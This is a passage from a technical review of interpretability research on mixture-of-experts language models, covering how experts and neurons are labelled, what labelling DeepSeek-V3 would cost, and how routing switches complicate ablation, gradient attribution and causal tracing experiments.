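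Of the neurons important to only one group, 66–83% are in experts that hold more of that group's neurons than its overall share would predict. These experts make up 13–23% of a layer. Most of them also contain neurons important to other groups, but the router still sends them more text from the group whose neurons are overrepresented. The difference is 4 to 26 percentage points of that group's routing, depending on the model.

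In this study, "domain" needs careful interpretation because a text's format matters almost as much as its subject. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice questions and texts that call for a written answer shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61–67% within each format. Token identity also plays a part, since common words explain some of the sharing between groups. But most of the gap between overlap within groups and overlap across groups remained when the team compared only words that all groups contain.

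Zhou and colleagues then tested the importance scores by deleting the neurons that ranked lowest. When they combined the scores from eleven domains and kept 75% of the routed neurons, the models retained 91–98% of their average performance on 13 benchmarks. When they kept 50% using the simpler of their two selection rules, four models retained 83–88%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B retained only 61% and GLM-4.7-Flash 66%.

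Qwen3-30B-A3B almost lost the ability to write code, and its score on the programming benchmark MBPP fell to 4%. When the team chose the same number of neurons using five domains that require written answers, the score rose to 67%. The low-ranked neurons in the first version must have included many that coding depends on. Labelling only "important" neurons to save work carries the same risk, since a neuron can rank low just because the sample contains little text that activates it.

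### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | What it measured | Examples | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Selection, by source of text | All tokens | Little specialisation by topic |
| Olson and colleagues | Selection, by word sense | 1,000 sentence pairs | Meaning changes part of the routing |
| Herbst and colleagues | Contribution of whole experts | 40 strongest passages per expert | One short label usually fits |
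| Lasy and colleagues | Selection, by feature | Passages with any token routed to the expert | Many unrelated uses per expert |
| Zhou and colleagues | Contribution of neurons, by group of text | 128 documents per group | Neurons for one domain spread over mixed experts |

One expert could fit every row. For example, the router might select an expert for Spanish text, dates and file paths, but the expert might write a large vector only when it has to close a bracket. Counting sources would show nothing unusual. The expert's most predictive features would fall into several clusters, while its 40 strongest passages would all be about brackets. This hypothetical expert may be an extreme case, but it shows that the inputs that make the router choose an expert can differ from the inputs on which that expert matters most.

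The differences in measurement don't fully resolve the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues believe that experts are coherent units, but a label that covers only the strongest passages can't establish this. Lasy and colleagues tested whether labels predict selection, which the labels from Herbst and colleagues weren't meant to do. A direct comparison would sort all of an expert's tokens by the size of its contribution, draw the same number from each tenth, and test both kinds of label on every tenth. If the short labels work only in the top tenth, they describe just the expert's largest contributions. Experts are more coherent than the clusters suggest if the short labels also work in the middle tenths. The comparison requires recording only the contribution sizes and the text.

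*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* proposes a common index of specialisation based on SAE features, which could make results from different models easier to compare. Researchers using the index would still have to decide which tokens to include.

Single experts may also be the wrong place to look for meaning. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that in six MoE architectures, individual experts remain polysemantic, while the paths tokens take through experts in successive layers group the tokens by function, even across languages. The paper also separates the part of each vector that affects the router from the part that doesn't. In DeepSeek-V3, the router has only 256 columns, so apart from the rescaling before the router, at most 256 of the vector's 7,168 dimensions can influence the raw scores (calculated). This leaves researchers a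 small part of the vector to analyze, but there are far more possible paths than experts to label. A single DeepSeek-V3 layer allows about 410 trillion sets of eight experts before the four-node limit is applied, so researchers would have to cluster the paths that actually occur.

### The cost of labelling DeepSeek-V3

Labelling all 14,848 routed experts takes about 30,000 language-model calls, one per expert to write a short label and one to score it. Each expert needs only 1,280 tokens of passages, split into 20 passages for writing the label and 20 for scoring it. Finding the passages for all the experts takes two million tokens of text, which DeepSeek-V3 could process in less than half a GPU-hour at Goodfire's speed. Even an expert with a hundredth of the average load would run on about 600 of those tokens.

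Explaining 2,000 features for every DeepSeek-V3 expert, as Zhuo and colleagues did for one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, would take about 30 million calls. Explaining every expert neuron would take nearly the same number, since each expert has 2,048. RouterInterp's call count is closer to the low end, but it needs a dictionary for each of the 58 MoE layers. Because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, labelling 256 experts with 45 features each requires at least 11,520 useful features per layer. A dictionary with 28,672 features, like the one Olson and colleagues trained on R1, would be large enough in principle.

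The next table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens and counts only the text the language model reads. It also assumes 6,000 tokens per expert for short labels, 20,000 for RouterInterp and 1,500 for each feature explanation. The last column allows one minute for a person to check each description. All the figures are calculated, and the costs are proportional to the token price.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Cost | Time to check by hand |
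|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short label per expert | 30,000 | 89 million | $89 | 250 hours |
| One RouterInterp description per expert | 30,000 | 300 million | $300 | 250 hours |
| 2,000 feature explanations per expert | 30 million | 45 billion | $45,000 | 495,000 hours |

The estimate in the RouterInterp row is based on the scorer reading all 100 passages for an expert in one call, and it excludes the cost of the dictionaries. Training them is cheap for small models. Lasy and colleagues trained four for OLMoE-1B-7B in about two hours on a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. For DeepSeek-V3, recording activations and training dictionaries across 58 layers would cost far more than generating the descriptions.

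For short labels, the largest expense is the time people spend checking them. One person could check every label in about six weeks of full-time work, but checking every feature explanation would take nearly 250 years, so researchers can check only a sample. A company or well-funded laboratory could afford even $45,000, but almost none of the resulting catalogue would be verified.

MoE models let researchers label whole experts as well as single neurons, whereas a dense model has no natural unit between a whole feed-forward layer and a single neuron. In DeepSeek-V3, labelling every expert takes roughly a two-thousandth as many explanations as labelling every expert neuron. Given the evidence so far, expert labels seem most useful as an index for choosing which experts to examine first for LaTeX or medical text. They aren't enough to establish that an expert does nothing else.

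Researchers may be able to reuse some of the labelling work across versions of a model. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance in successive released versions of two small models and compared the rankings. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the rankings the most, with median correlations of 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. Later training stages left them almost unchanged. If DeepSeek's models behave similarly, labels for DeepSeek-V3 would be a good starting point for R1. Researchers would still have to rerun the scoring step on R1, because a neuron's function could change even if its rank doesn't. That step needs new passages but no new labels.

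### What a pilot on DeepSeek-V3 would have to settle

Most of this evidence comes from models of 35 billion parameters or fewer, apart from Olson and colleagues' work on R1. The automatic labels come from models of at most about 30 billion parameters, because Herbst and colleagues didn't have the hardware for DeepSeek-V3. Lasy and colleagues name larger models and shared experts as the next things to test.

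DeepSeek-V3's experts could be easier or harder to label than those of the smaller models. It has twice as many routed experts per layer as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each one could have a narrower job. The shared expert may also handle common patterns, leaving the routed experts more specialized. But a larger model may distinguish many more subjects, and each expert has nearly three times as many neurons in which to combine them. The load-balancing bias also adds selections that have little to do with the text. Results from the smaller models don't show which of these effects is strongest.

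A pilot on a single layer would be feasible. For the layer's 256 routed experts, writing and scoring short labels takes about 500 calls, and checking them takes about four hours. The layer-by-layer method needs only one GPU for the recording. The most useful design would label the experts both with and without a dictionary, and test the labels on tokens sampled at their natural frequency from the whole range of contributions. Promoted tokens are the only part of the short-label method that works poorly in early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable, so a layer in the second half of the model would be better.

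## Causal experiments when routing can change

Editing an activation in an MoE model can cause later routers to select different experts, which can't happen in a dense model. The measured effect then combines the influence of the edit itself with the effect of switching experts, and separating the two takes extra runs.

### A small push that swaps two experts

The toy layer from the first section shows the problem when two experts' scores nearly tie. For the vector $x = (0.95, 1)$, experts 1 to 4 score 0.95, 1, −0.95 and 1.95. The layer selects experts 4 and 2, with expert 1 only 0.05 behind expert 2. Suppose expert 4 always outputs $(2, 0)$, expert 2 always outputs $(0, 4)$ and expert 1 always outputs $(0, -2)$. Suppose also that the second coordinate of the layer's output is the score of the correct answer.

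The researcher now adds 0.1 to the first coordinate of $x$. Expert 1's score rises to 1.05, which puts it ahead of expert 2.

| Run | Experts | Routing weights | Answer score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 and 2 | 0.72, 0.28 | 1.12 | – |
| Pushed, same experts | 4 and 2 | 0.74, 0.26 | 1.04 | −0.08 |
| Pushed, router free to choose | 4 and 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.54 | −1.65 |

The swap accounts for about 95% of the drop. A push of 0.04 would not change the selection and would lower the score by only 0.03. A researcher who tried only the larger push might conclude that this direction strongly suppresses the answer, when most of the drop came from changing a close routing decision. Trying several strengths would reveal the jump but require more runs.

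### Free and fixed routing

With free routing, every later router chooses experts for the edited vector. This measures what the model would do after the edit, which anyone planning to steer the model needs to know. With fixed routing, the researcher forces the model to use the experts recorded in the unedited run. This measures how the edit acts through those experts. It is somewhat artificial, since an expert may receive a vector that its router would have sent elsewhere.

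A researcher who fixes the choice of experts must also decide whether to fix their routing weights. In the middle row of the table, the choice is fixed but the weights can still respond to the push. If the weights were fixed too, the push would have no effect, because the toy experts' outputs are constant. Results from the two versions therefore aren't interchangeable.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, compared free and fixed routing on Gemma 4 26B-A4B and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like DeepSeek-V3, selects 8 of 256 experts. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of two or three chosen layers. They measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's score and its strongest competitor's. In the fixed version, the routing weights could still change in response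 to the replacements. The results cover 32 combinations of replacements on each of 24 questions.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that changed the experts in another layer | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Other layers changed, on average | 3.18 | 2.27 |
| Average size of the effect, free routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of the effect, fixed routing | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two for the same edit | 0.058 | 0.123 |

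The choice between fixed and free routing matters a lot for a single edit, even though the average effects are almost as large with fixed routing as with free routing. For a single edit, the fixed and free results typically differ by 54% of the average free effect in Qwen3.6 and 31% in Gemma 4 (calculated). Xu and colleagues also warn against treating the ratio of the averages as the share of the effect that doesn't depend on routing.

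Getting both measurements takes up to two runs per edit. The fixed run is redundant if the free run selects the same experts as the unedited run, so it makes sense to do the free run first and compare the routing records. At the rates in the table this saves little, since Qwen3.6 still needs about 1.9 runs per edit. Smaller edits, such as removing one weak feature, would probably cause fewer switches. Xu and colleagues ran 177 conditions per question with both fixed and free routing, or about 8,500 runs per model.

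Fixed routing also works only on the text for which the routing was recorded. If an edit changes a word while the model is generating an answer, the rest of the routing record no longer matches the text. For a steered reasoning trace, the researcher can measure the free effect on the new text, but the fixed effect only on the original text, in prefill.

### Why gradients miss the switch

Attribution patching is the usual way to avoid running the model once per edit. The researcher computes the gradient of the answer score once and multiplies it by each proposed edit to estimate that edit's effect. The backward pass for the gradient takes about as much compute as another forward pass.

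In the toy case, the gradient for the first coordinate is −0.80, so the estimate for a push of 0.1 is −0.08. That is nearly equal to the effect with routing fixed and a twentieth of the effect with routing free. Top-k selection is a step function that stays flat until two scores tie, then jumps. Expert 1's routing weight is zero before the push and stays zero under a tiny change, so its output doesn't enter the gradient, and the estimate would be the same if that output were $(0, -200)$.

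Taking gradients at several points along the way doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues write the total effect, as an edit grows from nothing ($t=0$) to full strength ($t=1$), as

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big],$$

where the $\tau_j$ are the points at which the selection changes. Gradients can recover only the integral. In the toy case the integral is −0.04 and the jump is −1.61, so even infinitely many gradients would give −0.04.

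Measurements on real models fit this account. Xu and colleagues took first and second derivatives at five points along each edit. On Qwen3.6, the average error of the resulting estimate was 0.055 with free routing and 0.00025 with fixed routing. On a subset of the edits, using twenty points instead of five changed the free-routing error from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar gap with integrated gradients, a method that divides a score among the input tokens by averaging gradients at steps between a blank input and the real one. The tokens' shares should add up to the total change in the score between those two inputs. On OLMoE-1B-7B with free routing, the discrepancy was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the expert choices fixed, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Fixing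 the choices also somewhat changes what the method measures, because the blank input must then pass through experts chosen for the real one.

Gradients can still be useful for ranking. Nguyen's free-routing scores beat random orderings on 91% of the tested outputs when the top-ranked tokens were deleted. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary attribution patching found 54% of the five strongest of 32 combinations on Qwen3.6 and 63% on Gemma 4, compared with 16% for random picks. That is good enough for making a shortlist, but a shortlist of five would miss nearly half of the strongest combinations on Qwen3.6.

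Xu and colleagues improved the estimates by adding a small model of the routers, built from the recorded scores and the outputs of all candidate experts, including those the router didn't select. This raised the share found to 79% on Qwen3.6 and 83% on Gemma 4. But for 32 combinations on Qwen3.6, the correction took about 112 seconds per question, while running all 32 edits directly took 2.3 seconds.

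Numerical precision is another obstacle. These results come from 32-bit runs. In earlier 16-bit runs, the correction reduced the five-point method's error by only 6% on Qwen3.6 and 14% on Gemma 4. At 32 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up about 2.7 TB, which would require three servers with eight H200s each (calculated).

### How many tests are possible

DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts, and removing each one in turn is less expensive than it sounds. For 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens, it would take about 740 million tokens of prefill. At the speed of Goodfire's recording, that is roughly 120 GPU-hours, or $240 at $2 per GPU-hour. Testing every edit with fixed routing as well would double the cost. (These figures are calculated, and they assume software that can apply a different edit to each text in a batch.)

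Most of those runs would be unnecessary for a question about a single token. Only $8 \times 58 = 464$ routed experts process that token, and removing any of the others at that token changes nothing. Sparse routing helps here because a researcher can use the routing record to see which experts are worth ablating.

A researcher can "remove" an expert either by setting its output to zero, which leaves seven routed experts in the sum, or by keeping the router from selecting it, which brings in the next-ranked expert. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) intervenes on the router, lowering an expert's score to the minimum to exclude it or raising it to the maximum to force it in. According to the paper, exclusion is the milder change because it removes one of many options, whereas forcing an expert in fills one of a few places. A forced expert also gets a routing weight as large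 as the top expert's, so forcing changes how much the expert counts as well as whether it runs.

There are too many combinations of experts to test them all. The 464 experts that process one token form about 107,000 pairs and 16.5 million triples. Testing experts one at a time isn't a full substitute, because their effects don't just add up. When Xu and colleagues predicted each combination's effect by summing the measured effects of its single replacements, they found only 69% of the five strongest combinations on Qwen3.6 and 77% on Gemma 4.

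One layer of DeepSeek-V3 has $\binom{256}{8}$ possible expert selections, the 410 trillion mentioned earlier. Mixtral has only $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ per layer, so a researcher can try all of them in every layer with about 900 runs per token. DeepSeek-V3 limits each token to four nodes, which reduces its count to about 72 trillion if each of eight nodes holds 32 experts. Running one token through each of these selections would still take one server about 160 years at Goodfire's speed (calculated).

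### Narrowing the search

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, use a measure that needs no edited runs. It scores an expert neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$I = \log p(w \mid u + g\,v) - \log p(w \mid u)$$

Here $w$ is the answer, $u$ is the residual stream before the experts, $v$ is the neuron's output and $g$ is its expert's routing weight. The method is called cross-level attribution because it also applies similar scores to attention and to whole layers. The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer, so a neuron that acts through a later layer can score low.

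They applied it to Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B, with three dense models for comparison, and identified the main experts for 12 kinds of knowledge. Then they blocked the top one, five or ten experts and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Knowledge | Model | None blocked | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
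| Capitals | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Capitals | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Languages of countries | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Languages of countries | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Languages of countries | Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Blocking ten experts, 0.7% of the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, reduced the model's score on capitals by 43%. Blocking the same number hardly affected its score on languages. Li and colleagues ranked the blocked experts by how often the router selected them for each kind of knowledge, so the results are as much evidence about frequency as about attribution. Blocking ten other frequently used experts would be a useful control.

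Some of the paper's headline numbers do not match other figures it reports. The abstract gives a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the score on capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%. Li and colleagues also report that MoE models are 37% more efficient per layer, measured by how much the feed-forward layers raise the answer's log-probability. The text gives values of 0.294 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.213 for the dense Qwen1.5-7B, but the main table gives 0.307 and 0.203, a gap of 51%.

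Shared experts could make the search in DeepSeek-V3 much shorter, because there are only 58 of them to test. In Qwen1.5-MoE, shared experts contained about three quarters of the 100 highest-scoring neurons. Both shared and routed experts were clearly necessary, though. With only the shared experts running, the correct answer was among the top ten predictions 3% of the time. Adding the top routed expert in each layer raised this to 82%, close to the full model's 85%.

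Li and colleagues also tested whether attention influences routing. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE reduced the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and the model's score by 29%. Forcing a particular expert in layer 20 to run brought the score back to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss. This expert therefore seems to be one important route among several for the head's effect on the score.

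Researchers can also narrow the search by testing whole layers before single experts. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the name of a fact's subject, such as "Virginia State Route 33", which weakened the model's preference for the right completion. They then restored the original output of one MoE layer at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. They chose the best layer on 128 facts, examined its experts, and checked the result on another 128.

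In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90, and restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46. Restoring other active experts in the layer helped much less on average. In Mixtral, the candidate expert did worse than the other active experts, though the pair of experts the router selected did better than random pairs. So an important layer doesn't always contain a single important expert.

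For DeepSeek-V3, the same search would take $58 + 8 = 66$ tests per fact instead of 464, though it could miss an important expert in a layer that looks unimportant as a whole. Lu and colleagues measured each expert's contribution with the original run's routing held fixed, so no other expert could take its place. They say that their results don't show what would happen if the model could reroute.

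Lasy and colleagues label experts using estimates of how removing a feature would affect an expert's selection. Researchers could use the same estimates when choosing edits, to identify those most likely to change the routing.

### Switches that nobody intended

The selected experts can also change when the researcher changes nothing. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers slightly affects the sum. That order can depend on the software, the hardware and the batch size. Like the rounding of compressed weights, these small differences can decide a near-tie between two experts.

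Reinforcement learning has produced the best measurements of this, because developers typically generate answers with one engine and compute gradients with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same text through the training engine, Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences were independent across the 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one (calculated), so the differences must cluster somewhat on certain tokens.

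These switches affected the predictions. The divergence between the two engines' token probabilities was 0.0015 for this model, compared with 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues then made Megatron use the expert choices saved from SGLang, while Megatron still computed the routing weights from its own scores. This lowered the divergence to 0.00075, which removed nearly 90% of the gap to the dense model. Their method, rollout routing replay, increased the time per token by 3.45% across the whole training process. It holds routing fixed in the same way as the experiment by Xu and colleagues, so this training tool could also be used for causal experiments.

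Routing replay has since become common. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this version from an earlier one that replays choices made within the training engine. The earlier version protects against changes in the model's weights but not against differences between engines. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-8B selects one expert per token, so a single switch replaces the layer's only selected expert. The training system presented in *Miles v0.1* (2026) includes replay as an option, but the reference run for GLM-5.2 leaves it off, so developers evidently don't always consider it necessary.

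The evidence on batches is weaker. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran each model through a sweep of batch conditions five times and counted the different answers in each sweep. The dense Qwen3-8B gave one answer per sweep, the dense Qwen3-14B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B each gave two, and the MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave three or four, averaging 3.8. The experiment didn't record which experts ran, and Qwen3-14B varied as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it can't show that routing caused the differences.

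Batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, can make repeated runs on one engine match. Ma and colleagues mention these kernels but don't measure how much they slow a model down. The kernels wouldn't make two engines agree if each orders its additions differently, so a researcher still needs the routing record to match activations recorded elsewhere.

These accidental switches set a noise level for causal experiments. Changing the engine altered routing in about six layers per token in the measurements by Ma and colleagues, while the deliberate replacements by Xu and colleagues altered routing in about three other layers in Qwen3.6. The models and conditions differ, but comparing an edited run on one engine with stored activations from another could show more accidental switches than switches caused by the edit. The unedited run should therefore use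 the same engine, precision and batch size as the edited run. Repeating the unedited run alongside different texts takes one or two extra runs per prompt and shows how many switches occur without any edit.
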